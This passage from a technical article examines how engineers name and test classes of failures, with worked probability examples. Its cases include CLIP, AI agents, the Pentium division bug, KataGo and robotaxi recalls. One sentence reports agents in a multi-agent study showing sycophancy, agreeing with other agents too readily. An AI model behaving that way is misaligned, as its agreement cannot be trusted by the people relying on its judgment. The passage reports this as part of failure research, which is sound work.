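| Facial landmarks, simpler simulator | 56.8% | 60.8% to 98.0% |

The failure rate was significantly higher than for random images for 25 of the 26 rules. But random images are a weak comparison, because they differ from the class in every condition. If a turned head alone makes a network fail, images matching a rule about both the head and the light will fail more often than random images even if the light is irrelevant. Testing the light condition would require images with equally turned heads and lower light angles. SEDE makes irrelevant conditions more likely, since it adds to the learned rule the range of every setting the rule leaves out.

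The landmark network's results are also hard to interpret because it failed on only about 20% of real photographs but on 57% of random simulated images, so many of its simulated failures may come from the artificial faces. Retraining provides better evidence that the rules apply to real images. After Fahmy and colleagues retrained the networks with images that satisfied the rules, accuracy on real photographs rose by 4.5 to 18.7 percentage points. Adding the same number of random simulated images improved one network by 4.5 points and made the other two worse. For the two head-position networks, though, all the real test photographs showed the same person.

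SEDE is also slow. Its searches took an average of 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more realistic one. Nothing comparable exists for free text, because no simulator has settings for "sarcasm" or "an ambiguous request".

### Asking a language model for the common feature

A language model can read many failures and propose a name for what they share, even when nobody has defined any variables. An early example is MultiMon, a tool introduced in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023). It looks for failures of CLIP, a model that many image generators used to convert a written request into numbers.

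MultiMon can detect failures without being given correct answers. If CLIP gives nearly the same numbers to two sentences with different meanings, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", at least one of the resulting images must be wrong. MultiMon searches a large collection of captions for such pairs, using a second language model to check that the meanings differ. It then gives the 150 most similar pairs to GPT-4 and asks what general kinds of failure they show. GPT-4 named 14, including failures to distinguish quantifiers such as "few" and "many" and to represent negation.

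Tong and colleagues then had GPT-4 write 82 new pairs for each name. For 12 of the 14 names, at least half of the new pairs confused CLIP, and for seven names at least three quarters did. When the researchers asked for kinds of failure relevant to self-driving cars, over 95% of the new pairs confused CLIP for each of four names, but only 41% did for the fifth, which was about attributes of particular objects.

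These figures depend on a similarity threshold, and only about 65% of pairs at the threshold led to a wrong image. Tong and colleagues therefore had image generators draw 100 of the new pairs. At least one image was wrong for 80% of them, compared with 20% of the pairs that MultiMon generated from random captions instead of failures. The two people who judged the images didn't know which pairs came from which group. The examples of failures clearly mattered, since without them the language models named only two of the 14 kinds of failure, and the new pairs confused CLIP just 29.3% of the time.

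The choice of examples also limits what a language model can find. MultiMon found confusion about time only in one collection of captions and confusion about numbers only in another. A language model shown only failures could easily name something that is just as common among the successes. *ProbeLLM* takes failures from the edge of each cluster and pairs each with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines one method that shows GPT-4o only the questions a model got wrong, and another that also includes questions it got right.

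### Named failures of AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models and agents on a large scale. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) has a language model sort errors by the missing skill, with instructions to avoid overlapping or invented categories. These instructions help but can't make the categories correct. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) merges more than 60 categories of agent failure from 27 papers into six, and acknowledges that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

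Such a list can easily miss rare kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) assigns 26 labels to 3,211 failed runs. A random sample of 50 runs contained 81% of the labels on average, but reaching 99% took about 2,000 runs. One of the rarest labels was sycophancy, in which an agent agrees with others too readily. A team that read only 50 runs might have concluded that its agents never did this.

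Most checks of these names test whether people agree on how to use them. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) accepts a set of names only if independent annotators apply it consistently to new runs. In *ProbeAgent*'s evaluation, people accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit past failures, but it doesn't show how often an agent fails when the described situation recurs.

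*ProbeAgent* comes closer to answering that with "sibling tasks". Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the report. A language model explains the failure and builds at least three new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. One might be a database query whose result the agent must save. The system checks that each task is solvable before the agent tries it. If the same error recurs in at least two thirds of the tasks, the system attributes it to the agent's general behaviour rather than the original task.

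This is a sensible way to reject one-off failures, but the threshold is lower than it looks. A task counts if the error appears in any attempt, and the agent normally gets three. If an error occurs in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance of seeing it in at least two of three tasks is about 73%. The rule also doesn't test the agent on tasks without the trigger. If an agent often forgets to save its work in any kind of task, a description that attributes the error to something specific to databases would still pass.

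### How to test a named class

*EvalTree* (2025) states a basic requirement that a model should do badly on examples of any named weakness when those examples come from the same source as the original data. A full test also needs a comparison with inputs that lack the named feature but are otherwise as similar as possible.

Suppose that a language model answers questions about a landlord's records and gets several of them wrong. A second model suggests that it fails on double negatives. An engineer writes 60 new questions with double negatives, such as "Which tenants did not fail to pay in May?", without seeing any of the model's answers. For each one she writes a partner with the same correct answer, such as "Which tenants paid in May?" Then she runs all 120 and gets these results:

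| Questions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| With a double negative | 36 of 60 | 60% |
| Partners without one | 6 of 60 | 10% |

The estimated precision is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 71%. Of the partners, 10% also failed, and the difference of 50 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. About six of the 36 failures would probably have happened without the double negative, so it accounts for roughly 30 of them.

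If 33 of the partners had failed instead of six, the class would still have a precision of 60%, but its name would be wrong or nearly irrelevant. Perhaps the model can't read the table of payments and would get any question about May wrong. Testing only questions with double negatives would not reveal this.

The engineer must also not choose her questions by their results. If she had written 180 questions, of which 36 failed, and kept those 36 along with 24 that passed, she would again have 36 failures out of 60, although the true rate would be 20%. Language models that write test inputs can introduce the same bias. MultiMon's instructions asked for pairs that a model with the named weakness might confuse, so its success rates measure how useful a name is for producing failures, not how often ordinary sentences with that feature fail.

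Good partners are hard to write, because changing one feature of a sentence tends to change others. A double negative makes a question longer, for example, so the engineer should include some long questions without one. Another option is to edit existing inputs. *TRUE* (2026) describes a method that adds a suspected cause of failure to problems a model has solved and removes it from problems the model got wrong, recalculating the correct answer where necessary. For the traffic signs, engineers could brighten the background of images that the classifier recognises and darken it in images that it doesn't. If the classifier then fails on the brightened images and recognises the darkened ones, "bright background" is a much better description than "low contrast", provided that the edits don't change the contrast of the sign itself.

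Testing is harder when a language model proposes hundreds of descriptions. Checking all 536 of *ProbeAgent*'s descriptions with 120 inputs each would take 64,320 runs. If engineers used a test that unrelated descriptions pass 5% of the time, about 27 would pass even if none were related to the failures. A description that passes therefore needs a second test on new inputs before anyone uses it to estimate a risk.

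## Why are failures dismissed as corner cases, and how have such judgements turned out?

Engineers usually dismiss a failure as a corner case because they think the test was unrealistic or because the failure seems too rare to be worth their time. Both reasons are often good. In the best-documented case, the people who called a failure rare were roughly right about typical use, but wrong about some users whose use was different. Other judgements have turned out wrong because an opponent learned to cause the failure on purpose.

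### The case for dismissing a failure

Test generators produce many useless results. Some of DDSET's generated inputs were invalid, and other vehicles caused most of AV-Fuzzer's simulated accidents. A developer who has spent a lot of time on such reports can reasonably expect the next one to be useless too.

Developers also can't examine everything. Hughes, in *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane*, points out that a few tests per feature are manageable, but that covering every pair of features takes a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of features, and covering every triple, with the cube. A program with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Time spent on an odd triple is time not spent on something users do every day. Luu's essay *Given that we spend little effort on testing, how should we test software?* cites an analysis of failures that took down a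 whole group of servers or corrupted data. Very simple tests could have caught 58% of them. It is therefore sensible for a team to write those tests before it looks at strange combinations, although 42% of the serious failures would remain.

Another argument for dismissing failures is that a search built to find them will nearly always find one. Suppose a search finds a failure in 99% of dangerous systems, but also in 95% of systems that are safe enough to use. Finding one is then almost no help in deciding which kind of system the engineers have. This is a strong argument against judging a whole system by the existence of a failed test, but a much weaker one for ignoring the particular fault, since the engineers now know where to look.

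A test that looks contrived can expose a fault that matters in practice. In *Experiences with QuickCheck* (2016), Hughes recounts 15 years of work with QuickCheck, the tool he co-invented for generating random tests. One customer, the Swedish payments company Klarna, had been getting database errors every other month for a year. "We know there is a lurking bug somewhere in the dets code," the developers told him, referring to the module that stored data on disk, but they had not been able to find it. Random tests found it using almost empty databases and a handful of operations, some of them running at the same time. A developer who saw only such a test could easily have called it contrived, but the same fault was damaging real data several times a year.

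### Do simulated failures happen on a real track?

When a failure is dismissed as the simulator's error, engineers can check by repeating the scenario with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this at a test site in California (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). Their car, which ran a 2019 version of the Apollo driving software, had to turn right at a junction while a dummy pedestrian on a motorised platform crossed the road, paused partway and then continued.

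Fremont and colleagues built a detailed digital copy of the site and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of the simulations. They then chose seven cases and ran each of them several times on the track:

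| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 15 runs the simulator predicted would be safe, 14 (93.3%) were safe. Each of the two unsafe cases led to at least two unsafe runs out of four, so both were real, and an engineer would have been wrong to blame the simulator for either. In one of these runs, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it.

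A single run on the track would have been a poor check, though. Three of the eight runs that should have been unsafe were safe, so an engineer who repeated the scenario once had a good chance of wrongly concluding that the failure was an artefact. Eight runs is also a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% that were unsafe would be about 31% to 86% if the runs were independent, but runs of the same case are not fully independent. The study covered one scenario, one car and only failures that the track equipment could reproduce.

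The simulator was more useful for predicting danger than for explaining it. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings and found three kinds of cause among the six unsafe runs. In the crash, the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same case, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and going ahead. In a run of the other unsafe case, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. So a scenario can belong in a failure class defined by the situation even though its runs fail for different reasons.

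Distances in the simulation were unreliable too. In one marginally safe case, the simulated car never came closer than 5.85 m, but the real car once came within 1.94 m. In another, the smallest distance on the track varied from about 3 m to 14 m between runs. Some of this was because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But when Fremont and colleagues put the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator, the simulated path still differed from the real one by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at its worst point. One possible cause is that the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope badly.

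These simulator errors can produce spurious failures, but they can also hide real ones, as happened in the near miss at 1.94 m. A team that distrusts failing runs for this reason should also distrust passing runs, especially those close to the boundary.

Track tests take too much work to settle every argument of this kind. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs. With a good description of the failure class, a team can take one or two representative cases to the track instead of every failing simulation.

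### The Pentium's wrong divisions

The best-documented dispute about a rare failure concerns Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. The Pentium divided numbers about twice as fast as its predecessor because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one. To choose the next digits, it used a table with 2,048 entries, five of which contained 0 instead of 2. If a division reached one of those five, every later digit was unreliable. Intel blamed a faulty script, but Shirriff, who studied the chip under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), found that a mathematical mistake had left out 16 entries, including 11 whose absence had no effect.

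Very few divisions triggered the Pentium's division bug. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, worked out the failure condition without access to Intel's design. In *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* (1994), he describes modelling the divider and testing the model on numbers known to fail and on nearby numbers that appeared not to. He found that a division can fail only if the divisor begins with one of five patterns of binary digits, followed by a run of ones. Edelman, in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, later gave a new proof that the run must contain at least six ones.

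A faulty Pentium chip can give wrong answers when the divisor is slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or slightly below any of these numbers doubled or halved any number of times. For example, dividing by 2.9999995 may give an error, though dividing by exactly 3 is safe. In one of the worst known errors, the chip divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gives 1.33374, when the answer should begin 1.33382.

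Intel's own testers found the fault in mid-1994. Intel corrected the design for later chips but didn't announce the problem. According to Shirriff, Intel thought that one error in nine billion divisions "doesn't even qualify as an errata".

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found the flaw independently because he distrusted his computers. His program added up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers, calculating each sum by two methods and comparing results between machines. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, recounts that he first noticed a discrepancy in June 1994. He spent the next four months ruling out his own code, a compiler that did have a fault, and the computer's circuit board. He also tried the calculation on a Pentium on display in an office supply shop. Intel's support line had no explanation, so on 30 October he wrote to about a dozen people and magazines, and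 CNN carried the story three weeks later.

### 27,000 years or 24 days

On 30 November, Intel published a 31-page defence of the chip, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994). It estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. On 12 December, IBM Research (1994) published an estimate of once every 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip.

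Both companies used the same calculation:

days between errors = 1 / (probability of an error per division × divisions per day)

They disagreed about both of the numbers on the right. Intel assumed that all patterns of binary digits were equally likely, which gives one error in nine billion divisions, and that a user performs 1,000 divisions a day. IBM assumed one error in 100 million divisions and 4.2 million divisions a day. Combining each company's probability with the other's amount of use shows which assumption mattered more:

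| Probability of an error | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | About 25,000 years | About 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | About 270 years | 24 days |

(The rounded inputs give 25,000 years rather than Intel's published 27,000.) IBM's probability is 90 times as high as Intel's, and its number of divisions is 4,200 times as high. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how much people use a spreadsheet rather than about the chip.

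IBM had a good point about the probability. People divide by the results of simple arithmetic, not by random patterns of digits, and a computer can't store most decimal fractions exactly. For example, it stores the result of 4.1 − 1.1 as a number slightly less than 3, and that number is in the failure class. When IBM added, subtracted, multiplied and divided short decimal numbers at random, between one in 3,000 and one in 250 of the results were dangerous divisors. IBM took one in 1,000 as a round figure. It also estimated that a dangerous divisor gives a wrong answer for one numerator in 100,000, and multiplied the two to get a one in 100 million chance that a division goes wrong.

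Even this may be too low for some calculations, because numerators close to whole numbers were riskier. If the divisor was 19.4 − 10.4 and the numerator was between 6 and 6.01, about one division in 1,000 went wrong. But IBM left out whole numbers, which are very common in spreadsheets and can't trigger the fault directly. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a trade-journal article from the same month, therefore considers IBM's probability an extreme upper bound.

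IBM's estimate of how many divisions a user performs is much harder to defend. IBM assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 5,000 divisions a second and that a user spends 15 minutes a day recalculating. Gwennap objects that most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second, and that a recalculation mostly repeats the same divisions. The fault always gives the same result for the same two numbers, so repeating a correct division can't produce an error. A user would have to perform 4.2 million *different* divisions every day to reach IBM's error rate.

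The same objection wouldn't work for people whose programs keep producing new numbers. Gwennap estimates that engineering programs, such as circuit or fluid-flow simulations, could perform up to 100 million divisions a day. At the error probability Intel gave, that is about one error every three months. A mathematician's program that performed nine billion divisions a day would produce about one error a day. The estimate of one error in 27,000 years was fairly accurate for a typical spreadsheet user, but it was wrong by a factor of 100,000 or more for these users.

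### Whose estimate held up?

Experience supports Intel's estimate for ordinary users. Nicely writes that in more than a year of use, none of roughly a million Pentium owners had noticed the error. If IBM had been right about typical use, a million people would together have encountered it about 15 million times in a year. Gwennap reports that over 80% of errors came after the sixth digit, so up to three million would have been in the first six digits, and it is hard to believe that nobody would have noticed any of them.

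Nicely also kept two computers with faulty chips in a public area at his workplace and offered a reward to anyone who could show an error in a calculation that wasn't designed to produce one. Nobody had claimed it after five years. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), an archived note from Wolfram Research, the maker of the mathematics program Mathematica, gives similar evidence. The company had found no natural occurrence of the error in its large collection of tests, and no customer had reported one from actual work. Customers did call to ask why Mathematica got the famous examples *right*. The program often rearranges a formula before calculating it, so the chip never performed the division that triggers the error.

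This evidence rules out noticeable harm better than it rules out errors, because a wrong division produces no warning and most people have no second calculation to compare it with. Nicely noticed the error only because he had a second calculation. He acknowledges that users' silence could mean either that the errors were inconsequential or that nearly all users were extremely careless.

Still, Nicely sides with Intel, though he had more reason to complain than anyone. He thinks fewer than 10% of users needed to worry, probably fewer than 1% would be affected, and an erroneous result on a Pentium was at least 1,000 times more likely to come from faulty software than from the flaw. Shirriff mostly agrees, and describes IBM's analysis as contrived. Both companies had an interest in the answer, since IBM sold a competing processor.

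The low estimate held up for most people, but dismissing the fault was still a disaster for Intel. At first, Intel replaced a chip only if the customer could convince it that their work required the accuracy. Gwennap reports that it tried to talk ordinary users out of a replacement, partly by saying that opening the computer to change the processor was more likely to break it than the fault was, which may well have been true. But anybody could type the two famous numbers into a spreadsheet and see the wrong answer, and a customer who had just done so was unlikely to accept that the failure would take 27,000 years to happen. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, told Shirriff that this ease of reproduction explained the outcry.

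About a week after IBM's announcement, Intel agreed to replace the faulty chips of any customer who asked, at a cost of $475 million. Gwennap had expected the selective replacement programme to cost less than $10 million. Nicely thinks the flaw did not justify spending more than $100 million, though he considers the recall appropriate as public relations. Intel erred less in estimating the probability of an error than in keeping quiet about the flaw and making customers argue for a replacement.

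There was also a cheaper repair, which depended on knowing the failure class exactly. Before each division, a program can check whether the divisor has the dangerous pattern. If it does, the program multiplies both numbers by 15/16, which leaves the answer unchanged but moves the divisor out of the class. Nicely estimates that this slows a program down by perhaps 20%, while Gwennap gives less than 5% for a similar method. The workaround couldn't protect people who kept using their old software, because developers had to add it to each program. But it shows that a team sometimes has an option between an expensive repair and doing nothing.

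### When an opponent wants the failure to happen

Pentium owners could trigger the division fault whenever they liked, but they gained nothing by doing so. Someone playing a game against a computer benefits from its mistakes, so they have a reason to seek out the rare positions it misplays and can make those positions come up often.

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It won by exploiting a mistake in KataGo's play rather than by playing well itself. Its most effective method was to let KataGo form a group of stones in a large ring and then surround the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save.

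Such rings are rare in normal play, so a developer who had studied millions of ordinary games could have correctly estimated that the failure class had a tiny exposure. That estimate would still have been useless, because it was based on opponents who weren't trying to create a ring. Human experts learned the method from the recorded games and could then beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. After that, exposure depended mainly on how many opponents had heard of the trick.

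The fault was hard to repair. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions constructed to include the weakness, which KataGo's developers had already done; repeated rounds of training against new attackers; and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against the new version. Most of the reliable new attacks still used rings of stones in some form. The defences had covered only the known examples of the failure class.

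Whether this matters for another system depends on who uses it. People probably won't often arrange pedestrians and vans to exploit a car that brakes late. But with a web server, a spam filter or a chatbot that refuses certain requests, some users will search for the failure and tell others how to reproduce it. How often the failure happened in the past is then a poor guide to how often it will happen in future, even if engineers measured it perfectly.

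### Robotaxi recalls

Koopman complains that companies too often use "edge case" as a "deflection excuse for an embarrassing news story". The companies' recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, are more informative than their press statements because the reports have to describe the defect.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and gave an unusually definite estimate: without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

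Such a collision would be rare for one private car, but a fleet that drove a million miles a day would produce one every 10 to 100 days. Koopman puts the chance of dying in a car crash in any one mile at about the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with three tickets, or one death in 97 million miles. At the lowest frequency Cruise estimated, this single fault would put someone at risk of serious injury about as often as all crashes together kill someone, and at the highest, about ten times as often. Cruise did not use its estimate to justify leaving the fault in place, but the company never recovered. It had already stopped its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

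A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows a different problem with estimates of rarity. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle, because it had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo corrected the software and recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024.

Encounters with a badly towed pickup are very rare when averaged over all roads, but they come in clusters. Once the pickup is on the road, every robotaxi nearby may meet it, and because they all run the same software, they could all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones.

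Other failures that look like edge cases are not rare in any sense. Waymo recalled its software again in December 2025, after its cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. American drivers see stopped school buses every school day. Encountering one would still be an edge case by Koopman's definition, but nobody could use that definition to argue that it seldom happens.

The school bus failures also give reason to doubt that companies can repair rare failures as they turn up. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses, without success. He speculates that retraining is less reliable when one neural network handles the whole driving task, because engineers can't easily tell which new data will correct a faulty behavior. If he is right, a company that promises to fix a failure if it happens again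 may not be able to do so.

Companies can also leave a rare failure unrepaired because the car can request help from a remote assistant. This is reasonable when the car stops and waits at a road closure it can't handle. It doesn't help when the car fails to detect that it needs help, which Koopman considers a serious weakness of machine learning. Clustered failures are also a problem, because a company that hires enough assistants for an average day may have far too few during a power cut, when many cars need help at the same time.

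### Why the famous cases are misleading

People mostly write about dismissals that went wrong. When a developer closes a report as a corner case and nothing happens, there is no recall or lawsuit, and usually no record that anyone would think to publish. Suppose engineers dismiss 1,000 failures and are wrong about ten. If five of the ten mistakes become public, along with one of the 990 correct decisions, five of the six published cases are mistakes. A reader of those cases would think dismissals go wrong 83% of the time, when the true figure is 1%.

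Shirriff notes that Intel's 1995 list of known faults in the Pentium had 21 entries, and hardly anyone remembers any of them except the division fault. He also describes a fault in some early models of the 386, an older Intel processor, that gave wrong answers when multiplying 32-bit numbers at certain temperatures and voltages. Intel labelled the bad chips as suitable only for 16-bit software and sold them anyway. There were some embarrassing headlines, but people soon forgot about it. Intel had reduced the exposure by restricting what customers used the chips for, so its decision was better founded than simply hoping that the failure wouldn't occur.

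However, some wrong dismissals also go unrecorded because nobody connects the harm to the fault. Nicely reports finding more than 50 other machine errors since the Pentium affair, from causes such as defective memory. He suspected several of them only because a second computer gave a different answer. Most users would have accepted the wrong result. The share of dismissals that turn out badly could therefore be higher or lower than it appears, and we can't tell which from a collection of well-known stories.

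Less selective records would help. Adams's data on IBM software, for example, cover customer-reported faults in general, not just the few that became notorious. A team could also keep its own record by writing down how often it expects a failure to occur whenever it dismisses one, then searching its operating logs for the whole failure class a year later. Without that estimate, the team could too easily decide afterwards that the failure had always been unlikely.

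## How likely is a whole class of failures?

The probability of a class of failures is the probability that the system encounters a situation in the class, multiplied by the probability that it then fails. Simulation often gives a reasonable estimate of how often the system fails in those situations. How often they occur in use is harder to estimate, because it depends on the rarest parts of the operational profile, where there is the least data. A team that records an expected rate for a dismissed failure therefore also needs to know how much that rate depends on its assumptions about the profile.

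### Multiplying and adding probabilities

For one encounter between a car and a pedestrian, the calculation is

P(failure in the class) = P(class) × P(failure | class)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(failure | class) is the share of the class's members that fail. It is like the precision of the class, but with each member counted as often as it occurs in use. In the earlier example, 170 of the 200 scenarios a team chose from the braking class failed, or 85%. If most real members of the class are milder, with the car at 41 km/h and the pedestrian 11.5 m away, the share that fails in traffic might be only 30%.

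*Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the same calculation for individual scenarios, multiplying the probability of each scenario by the probability that it ends in a crash and adding up the results. A class is a group of terms in this sum, so a team can add the probabilities of several classes as long as no scenario belongs to more than one. For example, "low light" and "people in yellow clothing" overlap, so adding them would count twice any failure involving someone in yellow on a dark street.

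Some invented figures show how this works for the braking class. Suppose that the car is travelling at over 40 km/h in 20% of its encounters with pedestrians, that the pedestrian emerges less than 12 m ahead in 1%, and that the light is under 20 lux in 5%. Suppose also that the car brakes late in 30% of the encounters that meet all three conditions. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a failure in one encounter is

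0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.00003

or 3 in 100,000. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would have three such failures a day.

The same fault also caused failures outside the class, including some at 36 km/h in near darkness. Suppose that a second class covers speeds from 30 to 40 km/h, distances under 12 m and light under 5 lux, that it occurs in 4 of every 100,000 encounters, and that the car fails in half of those. The two classes cover different speeds, so no failure is counted twice, and the fault causes five failures a day in total. Studying only the original class would miss two of them.

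### When rare conditions occur together

When a failure requires several unlikely conditions at once, multiplying their probabilities gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. People often dismiss corner cases by this kind of multiplication, but in the braking example the conditions probably aren't independent. The dark streets where cars drive at over 40 km/h may include many that are lined with parked vans, where pedestrians step out at short range. If a pedestrian stepping out at short range is five times as likely at that speed in the dark (5% instead of 1%), the fleet has 15 failures a day instead of three.

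Dependence can also make a class rarer. Drivers tend to slow down on narrow streets with parked vehicles, and a cautious autopilot might do the same. The table shows how much the answer changes:

| Close emergence at over 40 km/h in low light | Share of encounters in the class | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth as common as in all encounters (0.2%) | 1 in 50,000 | 0.6 |
| Equally common (1%) | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
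| Five times as common (5%) | 1 in 2,000 | 15 |

Even this range is too narrow if the team knows only the three separate percentages. Every close emergence could happen at over 40 km/h in low light, in which case the class would include 1% of all encounters and cause 300 failures a day. It's also possible that the three conditions never occur together. The team therefore learns very little about the class from how common each condition is, unless it also knows how often they coincide.

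The best remedy is to count the encounters in driving logs that meet all three conditions. If the class occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a million logged encounters should contain about 100 examples, enough to estimate its frequency with a standard error of about 10%. This is much easier than waiting for failures. The logs can come from cars without the fault, but those cars should drive in a similar way, since a new version that slows down after dark will meet all three conditions less often.

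### The most likely failure is a different quantity

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish finding the most likely failure from estimating the probability that the system fails at all. The most likely failure is the failing input *x* with the largest *p*(*x*), and the probability of failure is the sum of *p*(*x*) over every failing input.

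The fault behind the most likely single failure may not be the one that causes failures most often. Suppose one fault affects a single input that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, while another affects a million inputs that each have a probability of 1 in 100 million. The first fault causes the most likely single failure, but the second causes a failure in 1% of uses, 100 times as often as the first. An engineer who ranked the two faults by their most likely failure would start by repairing the one that causes fewer failures.

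With continuous variables, the most likely failure has no useful probability. The chance of a speed of exactly 43.7 km/h is zero, as it was for the exact accelerations at the crosswalk. A probability model gives only a density, which is a probability per unit, so its value depends on the unit. For example, a density of 0.03 per km/h is the same as 0.108 per metre per second. To get a probability, engineers have to add up the density over a range of speeds, so they need a class of failures.

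Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures of this single kind. Sun and colleagues describe an early version that used tree search and reinforcement learning to look for collisions between an automated car and one or two pedestrians at a crossing. Corso and colleagues explain that tree search builds a tree of possible disturbances, such as a pedestrian speeding up or an error in a sensor. The algorithm follows a promising branch, adds a new disturbance and simulates the rest of the run, then uses the result to update its rating of every earlier choice on that branch. Runs score well if they bring the car close to a collision without needing very unlikely disturbances.

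This method is a good way to find a failure worth generalising, but it doesn't show how often the failure will occur. The share of its runs that end in a collision doesn't measure how often collisions happen in traffic, and the likelihood it reports is sensitive to the model of each step. Sun and colleagues multiply the probabilities of successive events to get the probability of a whole scenario. If the model gives a dangerous manoeuvre half its true probability at each of ten steps, it will underestimate the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of 1,024.

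### Plain simulation and importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw scenarios from the operational profile, simulate them and count the failures. This works in principle for any system, but rare failures need a huge number of runs. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the approximate number as

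*N* ≈ 1 / (*p* × *e*²)

where *p* is the failure probability and *e* is the acceptable relative error. To estimate the 3 in 100,000 from the braking example to within about 10%, a team would need 3.3 million runs. With only 100,000 runs it would expect three failures, and it would see none at all about 5% of the time.

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because it deliberately simulates dangerous conditions more often, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a scenario in use and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests, the estimate from *n* runs is

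estimate = (1 / *n*) × sum of *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) over the runs that fail

Suppose that the braking class occurs in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and that the team takes 500 runs from inside the class and 500 from outside it, keeping the proportions of real traffic within each half. A run inside the class has the weight 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 150 of these runs fail and none of the others do, the estimate is

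150 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00003

This is the correct answer, with a standard error of about 7%. Plain simulation would need about seven million runs to be that precise.

The small error can mislead because it applies only to failures inside the class. Each run outside the class has a weight of about 2. If one of them had failed, it would have added 0.002 to the estimate, 67 times the contribution of the whole class. Even 500 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.6% outside the class. Importance sampling can therefore give a precise estimate for a known class while revealing very little about unknown ones. If the tests never include a dangerous condition, the estimate leaves out the failures that condition causes.

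The 7% also leaves out any error in the profile. If the class really occurs in 1 of every 2,000 encounters, the correct weight is 0.001 and the correct estimate is 0.00015. A fivefold error in the profile produces a fivefold error in the estimate, and more runs won't reduce it. If the team has kept its results, it can correct the estimate by recalculating the weights when better traffic data arrive, without running the simulations again.

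The best sampling distribution would draw only failing scenarios, in proportion to how often they occur. Constructing it requires already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods approach it gradually. The cross-entropy method simulates a batch of scenarios, selects the most dangerous (for example, the top 1%), shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats.

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It might estimate the chance that a car comes within 10 m of a pedestrian, then the chance that it comes within 5 m given that it came within 10 m, and so on down to a collision. If there are five steps and each has a probability of one in ten, the collision has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but the simulation only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten.

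### How much faster was it on a simulated motorway?

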